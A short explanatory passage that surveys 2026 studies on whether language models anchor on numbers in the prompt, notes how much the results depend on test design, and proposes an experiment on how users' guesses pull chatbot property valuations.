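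*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models and found that longer reasoning did not reduce anchoring on numbers in the prompt. Telling the models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring slightly on all five questions, but the overall effect fell just short of statistical significance.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes a finding by Owusu and Feldman that models can resist an anchor when they are confident but remain susceptible when they are unsure, whether or not they are right. If this holds for valuations, a user's guess would pull a chatbot's estimate most on unusual flats, where the user may also be least sure and most in need of a second opinion.

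No single figure for k would apply to all chatbots. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran an anchoring test in 2,430 versions, varying the model, the system prompt, the question, the distance of the anchor, how the model received the anchor, and the treatment of outliers. The anchoring index ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, with negative values meaning that the models' answers moved away from the anchor. Vaccaro points out that a researcher could pick three models from different companies that all appear to anchor like people, even though most other versions of the test would give different results.

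These tests measured the models' answers but not how people used them. An experiment on the whole exchange could have everyone write down an estimate, then randomly choose whose estimates to include in the prompt before the chatbot gives its own. Comparing the two groups would show how far the user's number pulls the chatbot's answer and how much less accurate people's final estimates are as a result. Meanwhile, users can withhold their own estimate until the chatbot has given its number.
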